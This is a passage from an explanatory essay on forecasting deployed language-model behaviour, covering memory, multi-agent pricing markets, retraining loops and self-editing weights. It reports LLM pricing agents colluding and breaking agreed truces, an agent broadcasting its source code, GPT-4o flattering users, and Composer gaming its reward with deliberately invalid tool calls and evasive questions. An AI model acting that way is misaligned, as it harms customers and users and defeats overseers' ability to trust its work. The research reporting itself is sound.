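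Predicting a memory before release is much harder than copying one afterwards, mainly because the developer would have to know what people will say, which emails will arrive and which answers people will reward. Real customers will not bring the same 97 problems each time, as Tablan and colleagues' simulated customers did. Computing power is a smaller obstacle. A person who has five conversations a day accumulates about 900 in six months, so a large developer could simulate a thousand such people with 900,000 conversations.

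Rare histories matter when a model has many users. Even if simulated histories matched real use perfectly, testing 3,000 of them without a failure would not rule out a failure rate of almost one in 1,000, which would mean almost 100,000 failures among 100 million users.

Memory also weakens some of the methods for testing a model that can recognise tests. A new account with nothing stored looks more like a test than one with months of notes about somebody's work and family, and a model might behave differently as a result. If testers leave memory on between trials, notes from one trial can carry over to the next, so the trials are no longer independent.

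A developer could avoid this problem by testing with real memories instead of invented ones. It could copy the memory stores of a sample of consenting users, attach them to the same frozen weights in a laboratory, and run the safety tests again. Any failure would be repeatable, and the developer could trace it to its source by deleting notes one by one. The results would describe the memories as they were when copied, so the developer would have to keep taking new samples for as long as people used the product.

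## Fixed models that react to one another

Most of the memories in the last section recorded dealings with people, but a model's context can also record the actions of other models, which may be reacting to that model. Similarly, what is profitable for one of Lucas's firms depends on what the others do. Several groups of researchers have put frozen models into small artificial markets, which allows a more direct comparison between a language model and an economy.

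### Two copies of GPT-4 as competitors

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 set prices for two competing firms over 300 rounds. The firms sold similar products, and each unit cost 1 to make. In every round both agents named a price at the same time, and a formula then divided the customers between them:

q₁ = 100 × A₁ / (A₁ + A₂ + 1), where A = e^((2 − p) / 0.25)

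Here p is a firm's price and q₁ is the number of units that firm 1 sells. The 1 stands for customers who buy from neither firm.

The agents did not know the formula. The experimenters instructed them to maximise long-run profit, without hinting that they should cooperate or that the competitor was a computer, and the agents could not send each other messages. The developer did not train on the exchanges, so θ stayed the same. Each agent's context held both firms' prices for the last 100 rounds, its own sales and profits, and two short files, one for plans and one for insights, which the model rewrote every round to use in the next. The notes helped in a simpler test with only one seller, where the agent found the most profitable price in all 12 runs with them, but in only 6 of 12 when the experimenters erased them after each round.

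With two sellers, each has an incentive to undercut the other. If both firms charge 1.92, they earn the most they can together, 33.75 each per round. If one firm cuts its price to 1.65 while the other stays at 1.92, the first earns about 41 and the other's profit falls to about 20. If they keep undercutting each other, prices fall to the competitive price of 1.47, where each earns 22.29 and neither can gain by changing its price alone.

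Fish and colleagues tried two versions of the instructions, which differed by a few lines. Both told the agent to explore many pricing strategies. The first then warned against actions that "undermine profitability", while the second encouraged risky or aggressive experiments and mentioned that undercutting the competitor usually sells more. Over 21 runs with each version, prices typically ended above the competitive level, but they were much higher with the first, sometimes above 1.92. With the second, they averaged 1.689 over the last 50 rounds, 15 per cent above the competitive price. Agents given the first version also said, when asked, that undercutting sells more, so the second version's remark about it gave the agents no new information.

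Economic theory did not help much in predicting how wording would affect prices. A third version included the statement that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit. In theory, this should lower prices, because an impatient firm cares less about the price war that undercutting might start. Human subjects in an older laboratory experiment did behave that way. But the agents' prices averaged 1.685, almost the same as with the second version, and their plans mentioned price wars more often.

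The broad result held with different weights. When the team repeated the experiment in February 2026 with GPT-5.2 and the first version of the instructions, prices averaged 1.79.

To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues reset finished runs to an early round. They replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, erased its insights, and let it set the price again. Over 3,024 trials, the new price was on average 0.039 higher than the original. Sentences that recommended undercutting lowered it by 0.038. The written plans therefore influence prices, but the effect is small compared with the 0.45 gap between the competitive price and the price that maximises joint profit.

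### The same agent with different rivals

As the only seller in a market, GPT-4 reached a nearly optimal price within 100 rounds in each of three runs. Testing one agent alone would have shown a developer that it sets prices well, but not that two of them keep prices above the competitive level. Asking the model would not have revealed this either. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it said no.

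An agent's behaviour also depended on its competitor's instructions. Agents with the first version charged less when their competitor had the second version than when it also had the first. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of competitors in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*. Their agents used DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, and the prompt made an agent patient or short-sighted by telling it how far ahead to maximise profit. Some agents competed against Q-learning, an older algorithm that learns the long-run value of each action by trial and error.

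| Sellers in the market | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| One agent with more market data and one with less | 7% |
| One patient agent and a Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| One patient agent and a frozen Q-learning program | 2% |
| Two patient agents, one using a smaller model | 21% |
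| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

A developer who knew only that two patient agents charge 22 per cent extra would have mispredicted prices in most of the other markets. Prices were highest in the market with three sellers, even though more sellers normally mean lower prices. The markets with four and five sellers did fit that pattern.

Keppo and colleagues did predict two of the results, the effects of unequal patience and unequal data, from a standard model of repeated competition. The numbers from the GPT-4 experiment show how such a model works. Suppose both firms charge 1.92 until one undercuts, and 1.47 for ever after. Undercutting earns an extra 41 − 33.75 = 7.25 once, then costs 33.75 − 22.29 = 11.46 in every later round. If a firm values each round's profit at δ times the previous round's, undercutting does not pay as long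 as

7.25 ≤ 11.46 × δ / (1 − δ)

This holds when δ is at least 0.39. A less patient firm will undercut, so one short-sighted seller is enough to upset the arrangement. The model shows that high prices can last, but not that they will. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that the theory of repeated games describes the outcomes agents could sustain but doesn't predict which one they will reach.

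Experiments by Bichler and colleagues show that the software around a model can determine the outcome. They used a harsher market in which the cheaper seller gets every customer, so competition should push prices down almost to cost. Agents that received the full price history, including the rival's prices, and set a new price every round kept prices high. Other agents received only summaries of their own results and, every 25 rounds, produced a list of probabilities that the software used to draw their prices at random. When two of these agents competed, prices fell almost to cost. In follow-up tests on a gentler market, hiding the rival's prices or summarising the history lowered prices more than any other single change, although results varied widely between runs. Bichler and colleagues conclude that a regulator who examines only the model and the prompt will miss part of what determines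 prices.

### Output that comes back as input

In all these markets, an agent's price enters its rival's context, and the rival's response enters the agent's own next context. In a simple example from Bichler and colleagues, the rival was a fixed rule that raised its price by one step after a sale and lowered it by one step after a round without one. From round 3, the language model charged the same price as the rule. Tied prices split the customers, which counted as a sale under the rule, so the rule raised its price and the model followed. By round 21 both had reached the highest price allowed, where they stayed. This was a single run, but the mechanism is clear, and a test against a constant price could not have revealed it.

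Such a loop can serve the goal in the prompt while harming something the goal leaves out. Researchers call this in-context reward hacking. Here the agent earns more profit but harms the customers, whose interests are not part of its goal.

Feedback loops also form where no prices are involved. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues) describes agents that ran around the clock in February 2026, with persistent memory, email accounts and a shared chat server. Two of the agents, Ash and Flux, ran on Kimi K2.5. When a researcher asked Ash to compare notes with Flux, Flux mistook its own earlier chat messages for those of a second copy of itself and began posting its source code to compare with the supposed copy. Ash described the mistake accurately but did not intervene. After about six minutes, Flux sorted out the confusion and ended the conversation.

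In another trial, a researcher told both agents to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question, and began by asking how agents coordinate. The agents talked for about an hour and designed a coordination protocol, then shut down the scheduled jobs that kept the exchange going. Flux also set up a background job that checked indefinitely for new messages from Ash. The instruction had no stopping point, so a forecaster might reasonably have expected an endless loop.

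An observer can easily misread such an exchange. In an earlier incident, a person was prompting the agents every few messages, but the agents seemed to be replying to each other without end, and their owner panicked and took Flux down.

Two agents in the same study, Doug and Mira, both used Claude Opus 4.6. A researcher separately asked each to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. The agents later posted summaries of their work in a shared channel, where Doug warned that the request looked like an attempt to probe their systems, and Mira announced that it would refuse such requests in future. The team found no record of the new policy in Mira's memory files, so it may not have lasted beyond that conversation.

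Here one agent made another more cautious, but agreement between agents can also give false assurance. Doug and Mira both rejected an email claiming that an impostor had taken over their owner's accounts. Each checked by asking the owner's chat account, which an impostor would have controlled, and then treated the other's verdict as support. Shapira and colleagues were looking for possible failures and did not try to estimate how often they happen.

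### Predicting one agent and predicting a market

To predict a single agent, a tester chooses a context x and studies the output y = f(θ, x, r). With two agents, each one's next context contains what the other has just done:

x₁(t+1) = x₁(t) followed by y₁(t) and y₂(t)

The same is true of x₂. An error in the forecast of one price therefore enters the forecast of both contexts and can affect every later price.

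The data from the GPT-4 experiment give a rough idea of how much this matters. With the first version of the instructions, each increase of 1 in an agent's own last price went with an increase of 0.484 in its next price, and each increase of 1 in the competitor's last price with an increase of 0.103. Suppose a change of wording adds 0.01 to the price that an agent would otherwise set in each round. If the competitor's price stays constant, the agent's price eventually rises by

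0.01 / (1 − 0.484) = 0.019

If both firms adopt the wording and react to each other, both prices rise by

0.01 / (1 − 0.484 − 0.103) = 0.024

A forecast based on one agent would underestimate the rise by about a fifth. If the agents reacted more strongly to each other, with a coefficient of 0.4 instead of 0.103, the rise would be 0.086 and the forecast would underestimate it by more than three quarters. These figures are only illustrative, because the two coefficients are correlations and explain about a fifth of the variation in prices.

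Researchers can still predict the market if they describe the agents well enough. Bichler and colleagues wrote a simple algorithm to imitate the agents that worked from summaries. It mostly keeps its previous probabilities of choosing each price, shifts them somewhat towards prices that were recently profitable, and seldom tries prices above its recent ones. The team fitted the algorithm to some runs, then replaced the language model with it in others, against the same kinds of opponent. Its final prices differed from the model's by 0.020 on average, compared with 0.033 to 0.074 for the alternatives. The team added the tendency to keep old probabilities only after seeing an earlier version undercut too often, but they tested the final version on runs left out of the fit.

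This short rule is close to the kind of law needed for the comparison with physics, since it describes how a frozen model adapts and also predicts where prices settle. So far it holds for one way of deploying the model. It does not explain the behavior of the agents that saw full price histories, whose written plans were mostly about the competitor. When one of these agents faced an agent that could see only its own results, prices sometimes did not settle. The agent with the full history set a high price, and the other learned to stay just below it. From time to time, the agent with the full history cut its price to win customers or went back to the maximum.

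### Running the market again

An experimenter can run the same market of frozen agents from the start many times, and the result is often the share of runs in which a behaviour appears. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in simulated businesses, reports that Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. With only 12 runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 43 to 95 per cent, but further runs would narrow that range.

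In a later simulation by the same company, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing vending machines for a simulated year and could email one another under pseudonyms, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Reece (2026) quotes an account of one episode in which all three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14 after the others agreed. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces over all the runs, Sol two and Kimi one. Each count also depends on how the other models behaved, because an agent can break a truce only if others have agreed to one.

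Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) added real people and their belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and their answers became the instructions for agents that traded for them. Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. Claude Opus 4.5 represented everyone in two runs, and in the other two each person had a 50% chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. The same seller sold the same broken bike to the same buyer for $65 when represented by Opus and $38 when represented by Haiku. Among items that sold at least twice, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers.

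Instructions to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices or on the chance of a sale. In the GPT-4 experiment, by contrast, a few lines of the prompt made a large difference. The models and markets differed, so neither result shows how much wording will matter in another market.

Anthropic could run the agents four times, but it interviewed each employee only once, and goods changed hands for only one of the runs. Afterwards it showed the participants all four results and asked them to rank them. Of the 28 who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 17 preferred the Opus run and 11 the Haiku run, so their reactions would have been hard to predict from the prices. In a market that lasted for months, those reactions would shape the next instructions people gave their agents. A seller who got $38 for a bike might ask for more next time or stop using the agent, and nobody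 could rerun the sale with the same seller to see what would have happened at $65.

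## Models retrained on their users' reactions

The people in Anthropic's market could change their agents' instructions, but nothing they did altered Claude's weights. Developers can also use people's reactions to train a model's next version, which changes θ itself. Each version is still frozen while people use it, but its answers affect how people react, and those reactions help determine the next version's weights. OpenAI repeated this cycle every few months with GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Cursor, which makes a code editor, has repeated it as often as every five hours.

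### A ChatGPT update that flattered its users

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updates a model. The company first fine-tunes the model on good answers written by people or by other models, then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

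The April 2025 update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as seeking people's approval, for example through flattery, instead of giving better answers.

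A made-up example shows how harmless changes can add up. Suppose training scores each answer by

main score + w × thumbs score

Suppose a model is trained to maximise a main score plus w times a thumbs score from users. An honest answer has a main score of 0.8 and a thumbs score of 0.5, and a flattering one has 0.6 and 0.9. The honest answer gets the higher total as long as w is below 0.5. If w starts at 0.2 and each of three changes adds 0.15, a developer who tests each change alone sees an honest model, because w is only 0.35. With all three changes, w is 0.65 and training favours flattery.

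OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that go into every context, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The first repair changed the input x, and the second restored an earlier set of weights θ. Neither could undo the conversations people had already had with the model, and ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

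Before release, the update generally looked good on OpenAI's standard tests, including those of behaviour. It also went to a small group of users in an A/B test, while others kept the old version, and the group seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, but no test required for release measured it.

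The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the problem because OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which had just become part of the reward. A model trained to earn approval should score well on a measure of approval whether or not its advice has improved. The expert testers' impressions were more independent evidence, and they conflicted with the test's result.

In an earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time. A click records how someone feels about one answer, usually long before they know whether the advice was good. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison had found that account thin. Willison (2025) likened OpenAI's later, longer account to the report that engineers write after an outage.

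OpenAI promised to treat problems with personality, reliability and deception as reasons to block a release, even when A/B test results look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, add a trial phase for volunteers, and announce even subtle updates. These measures should make another sycophantic release less likely. They help less with faults that nobody has thought to look for, and OpenAI says its tests will not catch everything.

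As far as OpenAI's accounts show, it released the same weights it had tested, so freezing the model for longer would not have helped. The mistake was inferring from good scores on one set of questions that the model would behave well on another.

### A new checkpoint every five hours

Cursor's Composer is a model that reads and edits a programmer's files. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the company trained it on live use, a method it had first tried on its autocomplete model, Tab.

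Each cycle starts with billions of tokens from people working with the current checkpoint. Software in the editor records how they respond to the model's output, such as by keeping an edit or sending an annoyed reply. Cursor converts these reactions into rewards and uses them to adjust all the model's weights. It then runs the new checkpoint through a set of tests, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, and releases it if it doesn't perform significantly worse than the current one. The cycle takes about five hours, which is possible because users typically react within an hour of seeing a suggested edit.

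Retraining quickly also keeps the training data relevant. Reactions to last month's model show how people responded to habits that the current model may no longer have. Training on those older reactions is more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. Even fresh reactions are noisy, so Cursor needs large batches of them to improve the model.

Coding models train mostly in simulated environments. Jackson and colleagues say that the computer is fairly easy to simulate but the person using it is not. Models can also sometimes tell that an environment is fake, as the Cursor researcher Federico Cassano says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*. Such a model might learn habits that it shows only in simulations. Training on real work avoids this, although the model could still recognize the tests it is given before each release.

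In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, users kept the model's edits 2.28 per cent more often with the new method and sent dissatisfied follow-up messages 3.13 per cent less often. The model also responded 10.3 per cent faster. Cursor gives no sample sizes or margins of error, and does not say whether the first two figures are percentage points or relative changes. Those two improvements are small either way, but the loop runs several times a day, so further gains could add up.

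### Two ways to avoid a penalty

Composer also found ways to score well without doing better work. To read a file or run a command, it has to write a tool call in the correct format. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call, so Composer learned to write invalid calls when it was likely to fail at a task.

Simple numbers show why this paid. Let a success earn 1, a failure −1 and a discarded example 0. On a task that Composer has a 30 per cent chance of completing, an honest attempt earns on average

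0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.4

A broken call earned a reward of 0, which was better than the −1 for a failure. Cursor fixed the rule by counting broken calls as failures, so they also earn −1. A real attempt now has a higher expected reward on any task with some chance of success.

The other exploit was harder to remove. Part of the reward came from the quality of Composer's edits, so it could avoid a penalty for a risky edit by asking the user a question instead. A good assistant should ask when a request is ambiguous, so Cursor could not penalise all questions. But nothing in the reward discouraged Composer from asking too many, and the share of responses containing edits began to fall steeply. Cursor noticed this through its monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the editing rate.

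Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more opportunities to cheat, because it can exploit any part of the system that collects and scores reactions. But they argue that cheating is harder to hide. In a simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score, whereas real users want working code and will not tolerate tricks, so each exploit serves as a bug report.

This argument works best for faults that annoy people quickly. A programmer who gets a pointless question instead of an edit will notice, and real use gives the developer other measures, such as the editing rate, to compare with the reward. But users' displeasure did not correct either exploit through the reward. The reward did not include the broken calls, and engineers discovered the missing edits only by watching a separate measure.

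Jackson and colleagues say their argument holds only if the reward captures what users want, and that condition fails when a model finds an exploit. The GPT-4o update shows how badly it can fail when users enjoy the exploit, which in this case was flattery. Users helped expose the flattery within three days of a full release, which partly supports Cursor, but the smaller group in the A/B test had seemed to like it. Some faults will not bother users for months. An edit with a hidden security hole may work perfectly and stay in the program, so a reward for lasting edits would count it as a success.

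Developers can also catch exploits in simulations if they look for them. Cursor trained Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, on 25 times as many artificial tasks as its predecessor. In one type of task, the model has to rebuild a feature that was deleted from a program. *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that the model worked out a deleted function's form from a leftover cache file, and in another task decompiled Java code to reconstruct a missing interface. Cursor found these exploits with AI monitoring agents. Close monitoring may matter more than whether the users are real.

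### When a model shapes its successor's data

Cursor's engineers stepped in when the editing rate fell. A simpler kind of model makes it easier to see where such a loop leads if nobody intervenes. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a bank may charge a high interest rate to a borrower it considers risky, which makes the borrower more likely to default. When the bank retrains its model on the resulting defaults, the model learns partly from the effects of its own predictions.

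Perdomo and colleagues write D(θ) for the data that people produce when a model with weights θ is in use. Retraining then means

θ(t+1) = the weights with the lowest average error on data from D(θ(t))

A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data that results from its deployment returns the same weights. It is then the best model for that data, so there is no reason to retrain it.

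The idea can be worked through with a model that consists of a single number. Suppose a video site predicts how many minutes people will spend watching a video, and displays the video more prominently when the prediction is high. People watch for 10 minutes regardless, plus ε minutes for every minute predicted. Each retraining sets the prediction to the average time observed, so

θ(t+1) = 10 + εθ(t)

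With ε = 0.5 and a first prediction of 0, the next predictions are 10, 15, 17.5 and 18.75 minutes, and they settle at 20 because people who are predicted to watch for 20 minutes watch for 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20. Each retraining halves the distance from 20, so the first prediction soon hardly matters. Starting from 100 instead of 0 changes the prediction after ten rounds by only about 0.1 minutes.

With ε = 1.2, the predictions are 10, 22, 36.4 and 53.7, and they grow without limit because every extra minute predicted now produces more than a minute of extra viewing. The equation still has a solution, −50, but each retraining moves the prediction further from it. People have to sleep, so the rule would break down at some point, and the formula cannot show what would happen then.

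A prediction can also make itself wrong by changing what people do. For example, drivers who hear that a road is clear may all take it and cause a jam. In such cases, ε in the formula is negative, and with ε = −1 the predictions alternate between 10 and 0 forever.

### The condition for settling down

Perdomo and colleagues proved a general version for models with any number of weights. They need three assumptions:

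- People's reactions are not too sensitive to the model. If two models' weights differ by a distance d, the data they produce differ by at most εd. The distance between two sets of data is the average distance that probability has to move to turn one into the other.
- The loss, which measures the model's error, is smooth. Its slope changes by at most β times any change in the weights or the data.
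- The loss is strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards everywhere, with a curvature of at least γ, and so has a single clear minimum.

If ε < γ/β, repeated retraining converges to a unique stable model from any starting point. Each round multiplies the model's distance from that stable model by at most εβ/γ. With squared error, as in the video example, β and γ are equal, so the condition becomes ε < 1.

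Retraining may never settle if any of these assumptions fails. Perdomo and colleagues describe an outcome that is 1 whenever the model predicts less than a half and 0 otherwise. Retraining then makes the prediction alternate between 1 and 0 without end, and no single prediction is stable. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that when reactions are strong, finding a stable model can be impossible or computationally very hard, but a random mixture of models can still be stable on average. In the example above, a developer could choose at random between predicting 0.49 and 0.50. The outcomes would be 1 and 0 about equally often, and no other prediction would do much better on them.

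A stable model is not necessarily a good one. Suppose a coin's chance of landing heads is 60 per cent plus a fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50 per cent. The stable forecast is 62.5 per cent, which is exactly right once people have heard it. A forecast of 66.7 per cent makes the true chance 63.3 per cent, so it is slightly wrong. Yet its average squared error is lower than the stable forecast's, because it moves the chance further from 50 per cent and so makes the outcome easier to predict. Perdomo and colleagues prove that under suitable conditions the stable model and the one with the lowest error are close together. But both are defined by the developer's chosen measure of error. If flattery made people want more flattery, a chatbot trained on their clicks could settle into a stable state that was bad for them.

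The theorem looks like the kind of law that the comparison with physics requires, and it applies to a system whose weights keep changing. But it assumes another fixed law, because Perdomo and colleagues require D to stay the same over time, so that releasing the same model on two dates produces the same data. Lucas attacked this kind of assumption. People who have used a chatbot for a year may react differently from new users, and a rival product may change what they expect. The survey *Performative Prediction* (2023) describes extensions to several developers who retrain at once, to effects that build up over time, and to people who lose trust in a model after bad predictions. Each extension needs its own limit on how strongly people react.

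### Strong reactions and a stable signal

A developer with ε = 1.2 can still tame the loop. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, adds a penalty on large predictions to the error that retraining minimises. With a penalty of strength δ, the video site's rule becomes

θ(t+1) = (10 + εθ(t)) / (1 + δ)

If ε is positive, the predictions settle whenever it is less than 1 + δ. With ε = 1.2 and δ = 0.5, they approach 33.3 instead of growing forever. They are no longer accurate, because a prediction of 33.3 leads people to watch for 50 minutes. But the prediction for a video that people would watch for 5 minutes regardless settles at 16.7, half as much, so the site still ranks the two videos correctly. Hardt's theory thus predicts what such a loop will preserve even when the model's influence outweighs everything else, provided that the outcome depends at least partly on something the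 model cannot affect, which he calls the stable signal.

Language models can form such a loop without any reactions from users, when developers train new models on text written by old ones. Let λ be the share of model-written text in each round and 1 − λ the share of fresh text from a constant source. Hardt shows that each round then multiplies the gap between the model's probabilities and those of the fresh text by λ. Even with 90 per cent model-written text, the gap falls below a tenth of its original size after 22 rounds. If the developer keeps all the old text and adds to it, the gap shrinks much more slowly, and the same reduction could take billions of rounds. These results assume that every round fits the data perfectly. A finite sample may lose rare phrases and facts, which is one reason other researchers worry that models trained on their own output will deteriorate.

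The mathematics applies only loosely to Composer and ChatGPT. The error of a large neural network isn't strongly convex in its weights, and five hours of training will not find the best possible weights for the latest data. Perdomo and colleagues also prove a theorem for updating a model in small steps instead of fully retraining it. This is closer to Cursor's practice, but the theorem still requires strong convexity and sets an even tighter limit on sensitivity. The theory is more useful to developers as a guide to what to measure.

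### One product name, many sets of weights

Someone who tested GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 23 April 2025 and again on 26 April tested two different models, because OpenAI had updated it in between without changing its name. OpenAI did not announce the update at first because it expected the effect to be subtle, and it described the changes in too little detail in its release notes. It had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, all under the same name.

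At one checkpoint every five hours, Composer could go through almost five versions a day, or about 1,750 a year. The argument from frozen weights still applies to each version during its five hours of use, and Cursor can keep experimenting with a saved copy afterwards. But if an outside evaluator needs two weeks to test one checkpoint, up to 67 newer ones will have come out by the time the evaluator finishes, and the tested version will no longer be in use.

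Each small, frequent update is probably safer than a large, rare one, but there are far more of them. Suppose each update has a 1 in 1,000 chance of introducing a serious fault that the tests miss. With five updates a year, the chance of at least one such fault is 0.5 per cent. With 1,750, it is about 83 per cent. To keep the yearly risk the same, the risk per update would have to be about 350 times lower with the frequent updates. The advantage of frequent updates is that a developer can replace a faulty checkpoint within hours.

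Comparing each version only with the one before it can also miss drift, a gradual change away from behaviour that was tested earlier. If the tests allow a drop of 0.5 points, 20 successive drops of 0.4 points would all pass, and the model would be 8 points worse after about four days. A developer can guard against this by also comparing every checkpoint with a fixed earlier one.

It is unclear whether Cursor still updates a model every five hours. Cursor did not mention these updates when it announced Composer 2.5, or in *Introducing Grok 4.5*, which covers a larger model that it trained with SpaceXAI and released in July 2026. User reactions still matter, since the training data for Grok 4.5 included trillions of tokens from Cursor, many of them records of programmers working with AI agents. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) says that Grok 4.5 rewrote the worked examples used to fine-tune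 its successor, and that automatic checks removed the faulty ones.

Product names have changed too. SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026 and renamed the editor Grok Build at the end of November (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*). SpaceX already had a terminal program called Grok Build. According to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026), that program kept its interface but now runs on Cursor's agent software and also offers models from Anthropic, Google and others. A user can therefore open a program with the same name and appearance as before and get different software around a different model. A test report has to identify the checkpoint, the surrounding software and the date for its results to mean anything later.

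### Forecasting the updates themselves

Even if nobody can predict next month's weights, people may be able to forecast some of the model's behavior from the rules used to train it. Both of Composer's exploits replaced a likely penalty with no penalty. Someone who read the reward rules beforehand could have looked for responses that escaped scoring and predicted that the model would produce more of them. Similarly, an economist who knows the tax code can often predict which loophole people will use without knowing anything about their brains.

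A developer can also estimate how strongly a loop feeds back on itself. In the video example with ε = 1.2, the first three retrained predictions were 10, 22 and 36.4. Dividing the second change by the first gives

(36.4 − 22) / (22 − 10) = 1.2

Hardt proves that two successive updates are enough to recover ε in this way, whether or not the loop converges. The site's operators would therefore know after three versions that its predictions were going to diverge. Three versions take 15 hours at Cursor's pace and more than half a year at the pace of GPT-4o's updates.

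The estimate is reliable only if nothing else changes. Suppose ε is 0.5 and the predictions have gone from 10 to 15. If a school holiday then raises the basic viewing time from 10 minutes to 16, the next prediction is 16 + 0.5 × 15 = 23.5. The same calculation now gives 8.5 / 5 = 1.7, which wrongly suggests that a stable loop is unstable. Frequent updates leave less time for outside events to interfere, but people's habits may take longer than five hours to respond to a new checkpoint, in which case the developer would underestimate the feedback.

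Hardt has a weaker result for a changing world. If the feedback stays below 1, two loops that start from different models but run under the same conditions become more alike over time, even if neither settles. A forecaster could then focus less on the details of the first checkpoint and more on the reward and the users. Above 1, a small initial difference can grow with every update, so a forecast would need the exact starting point.

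A developer who has saved a checkpoint and the usage data can in principle rerun one update with a different reward rule and see what would have changed. Rerunning two updates is harder because the altered model would have given people different answers after the first update, and their reactions to those answers were never recorded. The developer could use another model to imitate the users, but Cursor trained on real people because such imitation is imperfect.

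An A/B test avoids this problem while it runs, because both groups experience the same school holidays and news. A developer could keep a small group of users on one old checkpoint for months while everyone else received the updates. The old group would show how people's behaviour changes while θ stays fixed, and the difference between the groups would give a better estimate of the updates' effects. This longer comparison would also show slow effects, such as growing dependence on a flattering model, that an A/B test of a few days would miss.

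## Models whose weights change while they work

Each of Composer's checkpoints stayed fixed while programmers used it, and Cursor's engineers ran the training that produced the next one. A model can also take part in changing weights. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) had a model write its own training examples and instructions for using them, and gradient descent then changed the weights. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to improve a much smaller model by editing its weights directly, without any training. Astra traced the small model's tendency to reason in loops to a fault in its weights and changed 0.016 per cent of them. The model's score on a mathematics test rose from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent.

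In that case, a strong model repaired a weak one. Later in November 2026, Fan, He and colleagues had a model edit its own weights (*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, 2026). They asked Qwen3.5 27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, to get better at competition mathematics.

### How the model chooses an edit

A session begins with the model answering 256 practice problems and receiving its graded answers. At each turn, it can run code that reads or replaces weights, answer more problems, or read its own activations. It can run the network up to 20 times and code up to 200 times. The software blocks gradients and optimisers, so the model must work out every change by reasoning. Each edit changes a copy that the model can test, while the model doing the reasoning keeps its original weights.

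In one session, 80.5 per cent of the practice answers hit the limit of 4,096 tokens before finishing, but 96 per cent of the finished ones were correct. The model concluded that its reasoning was sound and that it had trouble stopping. It averaged its activations over 20 finished and 20 unfinished answers and took the difference between the averages as a direction, u. Then it weakened what layer 8 of the network writes along that direction:

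new W = W − α × uuᵀW

Here W is one of the layer's output matrices and α, the strength of the edit, is 0.05. If the layer used to add 2 units along u, it now adds 1.9, and the rest of its output is unchanged. The model had first tried editing later layers, but this mostly made results worse in its tests. Each test ran the original and edited weights on the same problems with the same seeds. The edit it finally submitted raised accuracy on new problems from 57.2 to 58.3 per cent, a gain that was barely statistically significant.

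Fan and colleagues then tightened the procedure. Before the model could submit an edit, the software tested it on 256 practice problems that the session had no access to, and the model saw the result before choosing to submit or withdraw. They ran eight sessions, which all started from the original weights and differed only in the seed. The model withdrew in five of them, three times because it had found nothing worth keeping and twice after the final check. It submitted these three edits:

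| Session | Edit | Final check (points) | New problems (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Raised one setting by 3.0 in 7 layers | +2.5 | +0.5 |
| 2 | Reversed one direction in layer 63 | +6.6 | +4.0 |
| 8 | Raised the same setting as session 1 by 0.5 in 48 layers | +2.5 | +6.6 |

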